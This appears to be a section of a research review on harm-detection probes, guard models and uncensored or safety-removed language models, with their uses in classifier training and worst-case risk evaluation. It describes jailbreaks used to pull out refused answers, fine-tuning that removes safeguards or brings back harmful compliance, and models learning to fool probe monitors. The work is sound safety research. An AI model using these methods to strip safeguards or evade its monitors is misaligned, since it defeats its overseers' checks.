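Harmful messages are rare in real traffic, so even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Llorente-Saguer's best probes had an average AUC of 0.982. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, they caught about 80% of harmful ones. If 100 of 100,000 messages were harmful, a detector with these rates would flag about 80 of them and 999 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

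Detectors with similar AUCs can differ widely in how many harmful messages they catch at a 1% false-positive rate. In the same tests, ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier from Google, had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful messages at that rate. Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting the percentage caught alongside the AUC, and anyone choosing a detector for real use should ask for it.

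A threshold set on one collection of prompts can also work poorly on another. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another public collection, depending on the model. OR-Bench's toxic prompts generally scored lower.

Tsatsos also tested the probes at their default threshold, a score of 0.5. On OR-Bench, probes fitted on four base models flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to reasoning models built from those base models, they flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless prompts. A service that blocked every flagged prompt would turn away many people with innocent questions about drugs, weapons or crime.

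This is partly because the probes rely on alarming words. Tsatsos compared them with a classifier that used only the text, split into sequences of three to five letters. On XSTest, the text classifier had an AUC of 0.728 and the probes 0.878 to 0.931, so the hidden states clearly contained information beyond spelling. On OR-Bench, the text classifier had an AUC of 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The weakest probe, on Llama 3.1 8B, was barely better than the text classifier.

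Tsatsos describes an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, whose probes for malicious requests had learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Simple word counts worked as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of messages. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fitted separate probes for many narrow categories of harm in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The probes' average accuracy was 90% on test messages similar to those in the fitting set, but 65% on messages from other sources.

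The builder has to keep checking the detector after launch. People need to regularly label a random sample of unflagged messages as well as flagged ones, because the flagged ones alone don't show what the detector misses. If the false-positive rate drifts from its target, the builder resets the threshold using recent messages. If harmful and harmless messages no longer get different scores, the probe needs retraining on new examples, because a new threshold won't help.

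### Probes against guard models

The usual alternative to a probe is a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a probe-based detector called SIREN and compared it with guard models made from the same underlying models.

SIREN uses every layer. At each one, it averages the hidden states of all the tokens, fits a linear probe that favours weights of zero, and keeps only the positions in the list with the largest weights. Jiao and colleagues call these "safety neurons". SIREN then multiplies the numbers from each layer by

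α = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

where f is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest scores of any layer. If three layers had F1 scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, their multipliers would be 0, 0.67 and 1, so the worst layer would contribute nothing. A small neural network takes the combined list and makes the final decision. On a 4-billion-parameter model, SIREN has about 14 million numbers to fit, whereas making a guard model means retraining all 4 billion.

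Jiao and colleagues tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. They reported macro F1, which averages the F1 for detecting harmful text with the F1 for detecting harmless text. Depending on the model, SIREN averaged 85.6% to 86.7% across the benchmarks, and the matching guard models averaged 70.7% to 83.4%. The largest gap was on Llama 3.2 1B, where SIREN scored 85.7% and Llama Guard scored 70.7%.

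SIREN had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on separate examples from the same seven benchmarks, so it learned how each benchmark labels content as well as what is harmful. The guard models followed their makers' definitions of unsafe content. Even so, the guard models built on Qwen 3 beat SIREN on ToxicChat and WildGuard. In a fairer test, on a benchmark of reasoning text that SIREN had not trained on, it beat the guard models by an average of 11.2 F1 points on the 8-billion-parameter models. Jiao and colleagues speculate that models pick up general concepts of harm from pretraining, but they did not test the models at different stages of training.

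*Safety Beyond the Interface* describes a simpler design, in which Khatri and colleagues passed the last token's hidden state at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B to a six-layer neural network. The network reached an F1 of 99% on the plain requests in WildJailbreak, but the researchers left out the requests that disguise their intent. On BeaverTails it scored 82.7%, compared with 84.4% for the guard model WildGuard and 89.9% for BeaverDam. On AEGIS 2.0 it scored 83.5%, slightly ahead of WildGuard's 81.9%. The researchers did not compare it with a text-only classifier, so the 99% may partly reflect differences in vocabulary between harmful and harmless requests. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and one layer.

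Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, ran a more demanding comparison. They had Qwen2.5 32B Instruct write answers, then checked those answers with four kinds of probe on the model's hidden states and with two monitors that received only the text. The text monitors were a Qwen2.5 7B chat model that they tuned for the task and Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of safe answers in calibration data, then tested it on new answers. The table gives the results for both text monitors and two of the probes.

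| Detector | AUC | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers flagged (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% |
| Probe on a moving stretch of the answer | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% |
| Tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% |

The probes' AUCs were nearly as high as the text monitors', but the probes flagged two to four times as many safe answers as intended. Based on the calibration data, a builder would have expected 50 false alarms per 1,000 safe answers, but the averaging probe produced 190.

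The results were closer when the detectors had to flag harmful answers while the model was still writing them. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% of harmful answers and flagged 5.8% of safe ones, while the moving probe caught 91.3% and flagged only 1.7%. The probe reused hidden states that the model had already computed while writing the answer, so Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation.

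### Whether an uncensored model is a better extractor

None of these detectors used an uncensored model, and no published study seems to apply one probe to a base model, an aligned model and an uncensored model from the same family. Qian and colleagues included an uncensored model in their chart but did not fit a probe to it. The closest experiments use safety-removed models.

Llorente-Saguer studied four families of small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters), each with a base version, an official chat version and a safety-removed version made from the chat model. The safety-removed versions scored within 0.003 AUC of the chat versions. With the best kind of probe, the three versions in a family never differed by more than 0.013 AUC.

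An earlier study by the same author, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), fitted its detector on 200 harmless messages and no harmful ones. It found the direction along which the messages' hidden states varied most and measured the angle between each hidden state and that direction. It then flagged new messages at unusual angles as suspicious. On the Qwen3.5 models, the AUC was 0.964 for the base version, 0.950 for the chat version and 0.952 for the safety-removed version. On the Qwen2.5 models, it was 0.959, 0.942 and 0.937, in the same order.

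That study also reports an AUC of 1.000 for separating AdvBench's harmful requests from XSTest's harmless ones in all six models, which is hard to believe for any harm detector. The detector used only the last token, and the paper's description of its method doesn't mention stripping punctuation. AdvBench's requests end in full stops and many of XSTest's prompts end in question marks, so punctuation may explain some of the result. Tsatsos compared harmful and harmless prompts within XSTest and got AUCs of about 0.9.

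Both studies show that suppressing refusals hardly changes how well a simple detector works, but neither shows how well one would work on a model that never had safety training.

A probe trained on an aligned model's hidden states may detect that the model is about to refuse, rather than that the prompt is harmful. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports a probe that separated 300 harmful prompts from 300 harmless ones with 98.1% accuracy in a 3-billion-parameter model. The model refused about 274 of the harmful prompts. If it refused none of the harmless ones, a probe that detected only the coming refusal would have been right on about 574 of the 600 prompts, or 96%. A high score on an aligned model is therefore weak evidence of which of the two the probe has found. An uncensored model that answers nearly everything would remove most of this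 ambiguity, because its hidden states would rarely reflect a decision to refuse.

The idea that an uncensored model would also make a better detector is conjecture, and the evidence so far is against a large gain. Safety-removed models scored almost the same as chat models, but they should have scored higher if refusal got in the way of detection. Llorente-Saguer's main tests used raw text and combined all of its tokens, so they may have missed the last marker before the reply, where refusal interferes most. But Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a builder using an aligned model can avoid that marker too.

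Both uncensored and aligned models can process harmful answers as well as requests, because a frozen extractor only has to read the text. Guan and colleagues' probes worked on answers from an ordinary chat model, and SIREN was trained on benchmarks that include answers. An aligned model's hidden states may become less informative when it reads a long harmful answer that it would never have written, but nobody appears to have tested this. One practical advantage of an uncensored model is that it can write harmful answers for the training set when aligned models refuse to. The builder would then need harmless answers from the same model, or the probe might learn to recognise that model's style.

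**Safety training may sharpen the separation**, but comparisons of base and aligned models conflict. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts lay further apart in every aligned version of a Qwen 7B model than in its base version. It compared the last token at the top layer using two principal components, which favours aligned models for the same reasons as Qian and colleagues' chart. Tsatsos's probes on chat models scored 0.016 to 0.052 AUC higher than probes on their base models, whereas in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* the base models were ahead by about 0.015. These gaps are small compared with the accuracy that probes lose on new kinds of message.

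*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* found a larger effect in the models' parameters. In models that had been through preference training, the researchers could impair the ability to write harmful answers without doing much damage to other abilities. They could not do this in Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training. Because the finding concerns parameters and not hidden states, it has no direct bearing on a probe.

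Two other studies disagree about whether harmful and harmless prompts become harder to separate in an aligned model's hidden states when further training makes the model less safe. *Q-realign* (2026) reports that they became much harder to separate at each layer. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, the harm probe's accuracy was 98.1% before such training and 98.3% after it. The harmless prompts in that test were everyday instructions, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a loss.

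**A second model takes extra compute.** Guan and colleagues' 760,000-fold saving applies only to a probe on the model that is already writing the answer. If an aligned model serves users and an uncensored one detects harm, the text also has to go through the uncensored model. This takes little compute if the extractor is small. Llorente-Saguer measured about 21 milliseconds for one pass through a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a laptop graphics card, plus less than half a millisecond to compute the score. The second model also doesn't have to write anything, unlike a guard model that generates its verdict as text.

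Guan and colleagues also tried using a second, aligned model as an extractor. They tuned a 14-billion-parameter chat model with safety data, then trained it further on harmless examples, after which jailbreaks succeeded 50.0% of the time. They then passed its answers through Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and blocked those that a probe on that model flagged. This cut the jailbreak success rate to 4.2%, while the share of harmless requests refused or blocked rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. They tested only existing jailbreaks, and an attacker who knew about the probe might do better.

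A probe fitted on one model family doesn't carry over to another, because the values in their hidden states are unrelated and the number of values may differ. Within a family, Tsatsos found that a probe fitted on a base model lost at most 0.015 AUC when moved to a later model, even though the harm direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Llorente-Saguer found the same in three of four families, but in Gemma 3 the direction rotated by 73 degrees between the base and chat versions. The transferred probe's AUC was still 0.922, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 17.5% of harmful messages, compared with 75.1% for a probe fitted on the chat model itself.

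A builder who adopts a new version of Dolphin should therefore fit a new probe. If the extractor is a separate frozen model, however, it can stay the same and process text from each new chat model. This avoids the problem that Tsatsos set out to solve, but it requires an extra pass.

### Training a model against its own probes

A probe can also be used as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested whether a model could learn from a probe to stop giving harmful answers, without examples of refusals. The researchers started from a safety-removed version of Llama 3 8B Instruct and from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its makers say has no moderation mechanism.

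The starting models had to comply with harmful requests, because a model that already refused them would leave little room for improvement, and any safe behaviour at the end might come from its earlier training. Neither the Llama model nor Mistral is clearly uncensored, since the Llama model was modified to remove its safety training and Mistral's training data is undisclosed. Using both still helps, because an effect that appears in both is unlikely to depend on any safety training that remains in Llama.

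The researchers fitted a probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails. They then had the model write answers of its own and adjusted its parameters to lower the probe's reading at each token. If z is the probe's weighted sum plus b, with positive values meaning harmful, the penalty for a token is

max(0, 1 + z)

A token with z = 2 adds 3 to the penalty, one with z = −0.5 adds 0.5, and one with z = −1 or lower adds nothing. A second penalty discouraged changes to the model's answers to ordinary requests.

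When the researchers kept the original probe throughout training, the model's hidden states moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary and the penalty fell to zero. But the model's answers still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how far an answer helps with a harmful request. When the researchers refitted the probe after every step, harmful answers became much less common. General ability stayed within 5% of its starting level in the versions they selected.

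The trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The probe's penalty discourages certain hidden states but doesn't define a good answer, which may explain both results.

Probes fitted from scratch after the training could still detect harm, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.87 on the trained Mistral models (0.88 before training) and 0.87 to 0.90 on the trained Llama models (0.89 before). The old probe had failed because the models' hidden states had changed, though they still contained the information about harm. A detector that reads a separate, frozen extractor would not fail this way, because training the chat model can change the extractor's hidden states only by changing the text it reads.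 The chat model could still learn to write harmful text that the extractor's probe scores as harmless, but this has not been tested.

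## Other research uses of models that do not refuse

Detectors built on hidden states don't use the model's output, but other research on models that don't refuse depends on it. Researchers use these models to find out what information an aligned model has learned but refuses to give, to produce harmful text for training classifiers, and to estimate how much a model could help someone who wanted to cause harm. Few of them use uncensored models in the strict sense, and most use base models, safety-removed models, or the helpful-only models that companies keep for internal use.

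### What an aligned model knows but will not say

Recognising that a text is harmful is different from knowing enough to give a harmful answer. A model might flag every request for a poison without knowing a working recipe, or know the recipe and miss a disguised request for it. The harm probes described so far test recognition. A probe that tests knowledge must instead predict the answer the model would have given if it had not refused.

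Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, looked for refused answers in three chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 6B Chat). They asked for numbers that are insulting, private or impossible to measure, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the percentage of a politician's statements that are lies. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. On average, the models refused 63% of the time. Some of these refusals probably had little to do with safety, since Gemma 2 2B also refused every request to estimate an occupation's yearly income.

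The researchers used jailbreaks to make the models answer anyway, and recorded the number in each reply. Then they gave the same model a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, occupation or person, and saved the last token's hidden state at every layer. They fitted a linear probe to predict the recorded number from that hidden state. Like a harm probe, it computes a weighted sum, but it omits the sigmoid because it predicts a quantity rather than a yes-or-no label. The neutral sentence doesn't mention IQ or lying, so if the probe succeeds, the name alone is enough to produce hidden states from which the probe can estimate the refused answer.

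They measured success by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the predictions rise exactly in step with the answers and 0 when the two have no linear relationship. For Gemma 2 9B, most correlations for occupations were around 0.7 and some exceeded 0.9. The two smaller models did worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. The probes worked best on countries and much less well on political leaders and invented people. The result for invented people is unsurprising, because they have no real weight for a model to learn.

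Shrivastava and Holtzman then tested whether the information came from pretraining. They asked the base version of each model the same questions, which it answered without a jailbreak, and fitted probes to predict its answers from its hidden states. They applied these probes unchanged to the chat model's hidden states and compared the predictions with the chat model's jailbroken answers. For many questions about countries and occupations, the base-model probes did about as well as probes fitted on the chat model. They often did much worse for political leaders and invented people, where the chat model's own probes were often poor too.

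The researchers say that base models have not learned to refuse, but Kissane and colleagues found that base models refused about half of harmful instructions. The difference is probably due to how the prompts were worded. The researchers' questions were unfinished sentences, such as "The average IQ of [occupation] is:", and the natural continuation is a number.

The transfer of probes from base to chat models supports the view that instruction tuning and safety training change a model's outputs more than the information stored in it. But the probes predict the model's own answers, which may be false. Shrivastava and Holtzman don't claim the answers are true, and nobody has a reliable figure for the average IQ of plumbers. A probe could also succeed without finding a stored answer. If a model's guesses about corruption, infant mortality and IQ all follow a country's wealth, a probe that tracked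 only wealth would predict all three fairly well.

Jailbreaks may also affect the answers they elicit. When the researchers fitted probes on hidden states from the jailbreak prompts themselves, the predictions usually improved. With one of the two jailbreaks, the correlation rose by more than 0.1 for nearly every question. They note that this may mean the models make up some answers in response to the prompt.

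To find out whether a model uses this information elsewhere, the researchers had it compare up to 15,000 random pairs for each question, for example by choosing which of two occupations has more women. They then used a Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into a score for each occupation. In Gemma 2 9B, the probes' predictions and these scores ranked occupations similarly for IQ and for the percentage of women, with rank correlations above 0.7.

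The researchers take this as a sign that the model uses the information the probes find. However, the comparisons also came from jailbroken replies, so the agreement may show only that the model answers consistently. A stronger test would be to alter the hidden states along the probe's direction and check whether the choices change, as Zhao and colleagues did for harmfulness.

### Training histories behind identical refusals

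Two models can refuse equally often and still differ in what their hidden states contain. *DANGERLENS*, by researchers at Peking University and China Mobile, tests this with copies of the same Qwen1.5 model. The researchers trained one copy on 1,000 safe answers to harmful requests, and another on 1,000 harmful answers and then the same safe answers. They did this three times each for models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters.

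After the safety training, both copies complied with almost none of the 320 harmful requests in HarmBench. The researchers then trained both on harmful answers again and measured how quickly compliance returned. The table gives the average share of requests that each model complied with.

| Model and training history | Before retraining | After 200 harmful examples | After 1,000 harmful examples |
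|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, safe answers only | 0.2% | 18.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.5 billion, harmful answers first | 0.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| 4 billion, safe answers only | 0.2% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| 4 billion, harmful answers first | 0.0% | 44.8% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion, safe answers only | 0.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| 7 billion, harmful answers first | 0.0% | 47.3% | 51.5% |

Models with earlier harmful training generally relapsed faster. The gap was widest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 12 percentage points after 200 examples. It had closed by 800 examples. In the largest model, the four-point gap after 200 examples was smaller than the variation between training runs.

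The researchers also examined the models' hidden states while the models were still refusing. They used a Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that multiplies a middle layer's hidden state by a matrix fitted to that model before turning it into words. The matrix accounts for what the later layers would do to the state. The researchers listed the 20 most probable words at each layer and at four points in the answer. A language model that was not told which copy the words came from judged whether each word was relevant to the request and what role it played.

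The roles are meant to separate recognising harm from having harmful knowledge. If someone asks how to break into an email account, "theft" might name the harmful goal and "credentials" a means of achieving it. "Illegal" would be a sign of recognising the harm, and "report" would be a protective response. The researchers counted only the goals and means. The models with earlier harmful training had more of these words at all three sizes, most clearly in the middle and later layers, and in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and type of hazard.

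The difference was small and depended on how it was measured. It was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. In a check on one training run per model size, the difference was about half as large or less in the two bigger models when measured with the ordinary logit lens, and there was none in the smallest.

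The method is weakest at separating recognition from knowledge. Human annotators confirmed that 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms were relevant, but they didn't check the terms' roles, which rest on the language model's judgement. Single words are also hard to assign to a role. In one case, "phishing" appeared in the lists while the model was refusing, and the judge counted it as a means of deception. After 200 harmful examples, the model used the word in an unsafe answer to the same request. But the word could also just identify the request as a scam, so its presence in a list doesn't show that the model knows how to run one.

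The difference might also come from additional training of any kind, since no copy received 1,000 extra harmless examples. The harmful examples came in much smaller batches and so produced about 250 parameter updates, compared with about 16 from the safe examples. Safety training this brief might leave more of the earlier training in place than a developer's full process would.

The results are still relevant to Hartford's proposal to release uncensored models and let each owner add alignment later. The resulting model might refuse as often as one aligned from the start but lose its refusals faster. This evidence is indirect, because an uncensored model has mostly learned from ordinary answers, while the models in *DANGERLENS* had learned from harmful ones.

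### Harmful text for training classifiers

A classifier that detects harmful text needs examples of it, and aligned models usually refuse to write them. *PersonaHate* (2026) tested three commercial models with 3,400 direct requests each for hateful training text. GPT-4o mini refused 96.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused all of them. These counts are approximate because they come from a simple search for refusal phrases.

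Refusals can distort a dataset as well as shrink it. If a model refuses to write hateful text about some groups but not others, a classifier trained on its output may miss hatred of the groups left out. Text from aligned models may also be slightly more uniform, as Tuck and Verma found with tweets.

Some researchers therefore generate the harmful examples with a model that doesn't refuse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, a study of agents that plan a research task, search the web and write a long report. They wanted to know why such agents comply with harmful requests that the underlying model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, would normally refuse. They fitted a linear harm probe on QwQ-32B's top layer and used a safety-removed version of Qwen3 8B to write harmful answers for the training data.

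The dataset had 3,780 harmful and 5,017 harmless examples. On held-out examples, the probe was 91.12% accurate, while a classifier that labelled everything harmless would have been right about 57% of the time. The researchers labelled harmful questions as harmful, whether alone or with helpful answers. They labelled ordinary conversations and harmful questions followed by refusals as harmless. These labels suit a probe that judges whole exchanges, but they mix harm with compliance, so the probe could have scored well partly by detecting refusals.

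Chen and colleagues then applied the probe to the agent's successive steps. The probe classified the agent's hidden states as roughly neutral while the agent was gathering web pages. It classified them as harmful while the agent was writing the report, but a separate refusal probe did not indicate that the model was about to refuse. This is further evidence that a model can recognize harm without refusing. The evidence is limited because the harm probe's labels depended on refusals and its training data included no long research reports like the ones it was applied to.

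Anthropic's researchers use helpful-only models on a larger scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they train classifiers, which are separate language models that check a chat model's inputs and outputs. They start from a "constitution", a written description of the categories of content that the classifiers should deal with. A helpful-only model writes queries covering those categories, then both harmful and harmless answers to each query. Another model removes any refusals, and the researchers alter the remaining examples to make them more diverse.

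The last model is needed because even a model trained only to be helpful sometimes refuses, as Hartford's filtered models do. If some of the answers labelled "harmful" were refusals, the classifier could learn to treat an apology as a sign of harm and block an aligned model's correct refusals.

Generated data can also train a probe on an aligned model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden states of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 together. The probe learned to predict the probability of harm that a larger classifier assigned to each exchange, rather than a yes-or-no label. About a quarter of the available exchanges was enough, and using more did not improve the probe.

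The tests covered exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with every system set to block 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe combined with a small separate classifier could resist attacks better than the classifier alone, using about a hundredth of the computation. The probe can screen every exchange with little computation and pass only suspicious ones to the classifier.

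The combination works well because the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers. For example, two detectors might each miss 10% of harmful messages, with a message getting through only if both miss it. Then 1% of harmful messages would get through if the detectors' mistakes were fully independent, and 10% would if they always missed the same messages.

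### Does alignment make a model worse at detecting slurs?

Yang (2024) concludes in *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* that training a model not to write offensive text makes it worse at detecting such text. This would be a strong reason to build detectors on uncensored models, but the evidence is thin.

Yang fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe, on sentence-level hidden states from NV-Embed-v2, a model built on Mistral 7B that turns text into lists of numbers. The data came from 135,556 social-media comments that people had labelled. The classifier was 94% accurate on the test comments. When Yang reviewed a sample of its disagreements with the human labels, the classifier seemed to be right in 70% of them. It classified long comments better than the annotators had, but missed some short, obvious ones that combined a racial slur with swearing.

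Yang considered several explanations and could not rule out two. Mistral 7B may have learned to avoid slurs before NV-Embed-v2's developers used it, or an early stage of NV-Embed-v2's own training, which included little toxic text, may have weakened its ability to represent such text. To test the first explanation, Yang asked Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 for the most offensive slur against Black people. The model answered with the euphemism "N-word", and Yang concluded that self-censorship in Mistral had reduced the classifier's ability to detect slurs.

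The test does not show that alignment makes a model worse at detecting slurs. The model's reply also described the word as highly derogatory, so the model recognised it as offensive. The test concerns what a model is willing to write, which may have little to do with what it can detect. Yang also tested the chat version of Mistral 7B, not its base version, and even the chat version probably had little safety training. Nobody compared classifiers built on aligned and unaligned versions of the same model, and nobody tested the other explanation. The claim is therefore still a hypothesis, and Llorente-Saguer's results with safety-removed models are some evidence against it.

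### When a classifier learns one model's style

A classifier trained on harmful text from a single model may learn to recognise that model's style rather than harmful content. Suppose a builder collects 500 harmful answers from a small uncensored model and 500 harmless answers from other chat models. The uncensored model starts 450 of its answers with "Sure! Here are", and the others start 25 that way. A classifier that checked only the opening words would correctly label 450 harmful answers and 475 harmless ones, an accuracy of 92.5%. Testing it on held-out answers from the same models would not reveal the problem. The classifier would then miss a threat written by a person, because the threat would not open with those words.

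Chen and colleagues' probe could have a milder form of this fault, because one safety-removed model wrote all the harmful answers in its data. There is no evidence that it does, but 91% accuracy on a random split of the same data cannot rule it out. Testing the probe on harmful answers from a different model or from people would be more informative, because probes often do worse on text from new sources.

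Anthropic reduces the risk by having the same helpful-only model write harmful and harmless answers to each query. The writing style and the subject of the query are then much the same for both kinds of answer, so the classifier has fewer shortcuts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar safeguard to keep a classifier from learning topics instead of harm. Its constitution sets out the harmful behaviour to block and the legitimate uses of the same subject to allow, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. The researchers fixed these rules before generating any data.

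A balanced dataset still contains only the kinds of harmful text that the model that generated it can produce. A small model might give vague or wrong instructions for making a weapon, and a classifier trained on them could miss a competent answer in technical language. It could also miss slang that the model never learned, or forms of abuse that appeared after the model was pretrained. Using several models and including text written by people both help.

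Human labels have problems too. Yang found statistically significant differences, associated with annotators' race and gender, in how they labelled comments containing an anti-Black slur, though the method couldn't show which annotators were stricter. A model would label more consistently, but any bias it had would affect the whole dataset.

### Estimating worst-case capability

Refusals make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a test has 100 questions about dangerous biology, and an aligned model refuses 80 and correctly answers 15 of the other 20. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score is 15%. A helpful-only version that answered all 100 questions with the same accuracy would score 75%. Anyone who wants to know how much the model could help someone misuse it needs the second figure.

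When OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, its open-weight models, in August 2025, the version for release scored zero on a test that asks for free-form answers about planning biological attacks, because it refused to answer. The company's researchers argue that testing only the released version of an open-weight model is a mistake, since anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, without releasing the result.

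They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first made a version that almost never refused but kept most of its general abilities, which they checked on benchmarks including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This check is necessary because a version that had lost its abilities along with its refusals would make the original look safer than it is. They then trained the model to do as well as possible on biology, with access to a web browser, and on cybersecurity.

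The comparisons used OpenAI's risk scale, on which a "High" rating in biology means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. One comparison model was a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. It represented the help an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

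| Compared with | Result for the retrained gpt-oss in biology |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only o3 | One point better on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, worse on OpenAI's other tests |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, though on most tests another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before retraining |
| Human experts | Better on free-form questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols |

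SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In cybersecurity, it did worse than o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this retraining had not brought the model to High capability in either field. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

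Training a model not to refuse can help show whether it lacks knowledge or only withholds it. OpenAI had filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several collections of biological text. Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini, which did not have the same data reduction, the training that stopped gpt-oss from refusing. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, as they did on general ones. Halving the text evidently removed little of the knowledge these tests measure, though a more thorough filter might remove more.

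The study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because the researchers did not retrain the other open-weight models in the same way, and those models would presumably have improved too. On the other hand, the tests measure only what OpenAI's methods could draw out at the time, and an attacker might later find better ones. Most of the biology tests also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so they are only indirect evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory.

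A helpful-only version of a closed model gives a rough upper limit on the help that someone using the model through a website could get by evading its refusals, because they can't change its parameters. It doesn't give this limit for an open-weight model, because someone who downloads the model can also train it on the subject they care about.

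## Who makes, copies and misuses uncensored models

Most models that people call uncensored come from hobbyists and small teams, who upload them to Hugging Face for anyone to download. Other hobbyists copy them, and developers build applications on the copies. Researchers who count uncensored models include both models whose safeguards were removed and chat models tuned without safety data.

### How many models there are

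10a Labs counted repositories that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. A repository is a page with a model's files, so two repositories can hold the same model. The researchers searched for 55 keywords in several languages and went through everything 15 prolific makers had published. They found 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 sorted into categories. A model counted as an original if somebody had intentionally changed its safety behaviour, and as a compressed copy if somebody had only repackaged such a model in a smaller format. GPT-5 rejected 30% of the candidates and classed the rest as 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges (blends of several models) and 178 datasets. The researchers did not check a sample of these decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

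*Consiglieres in the Shadow* used a different method because many model pages give little information about how the model was made. Lin and colleagues built a graph in which each point is a model or a dataset and each link records that one came from another. A model's page may not mention refusals but may list a training set known to be full of harmful text. That link suggests that the model is uncensored, and that models later made from it may be too. The researchers labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, along with 171 datasets, then trained a neural network to predict the labels of other models from their descriptions and links.

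Of the 17,104 models the researchers had collected by July 2025, the network classified 11,598 as uncensored. Its precision and recall were both about 99% on labelled models held back from training. However, the labels came from tags, directory listings and makers' descriptions, so these scores measure agreement with how people describe the models. The researchers also gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 of the models classified as uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the prompts without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 censored models. A model classified as uncensored may therefore still refuse quite often.

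*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories up to 9 September 2025, using keywords that ranged from "uncensored" and "jailbreak" to "roleplay". A role-play model may have all its refusals intact. Sokhansanj also tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The 20 were chosen partly because they looked modified, so the result does not show how many of the 8,608 had lost their refusals. Sokhansanj (2026) published a two-page notice on the paper in the same journal, which is worth checking before relying on the exact figures.

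| Study | Period | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | Any model that lacks proper safeguards, including base models | 11,598, of which 8,647 were compressed copies |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Text-generating models that matched a keyword | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Models whose safety behaviour somebody intentionally changed, and copies of them | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |

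Compressed copies explain much of the difference between the headline numbers. Without copies and merges, Lin and colleagues' total falls to roughly 2,200. 10a Labs reports about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, which adds up to about 1,960 by the end of October. The two totals are fairly close, though the studies cover different years and Lin and colleagues include unmodified base models.

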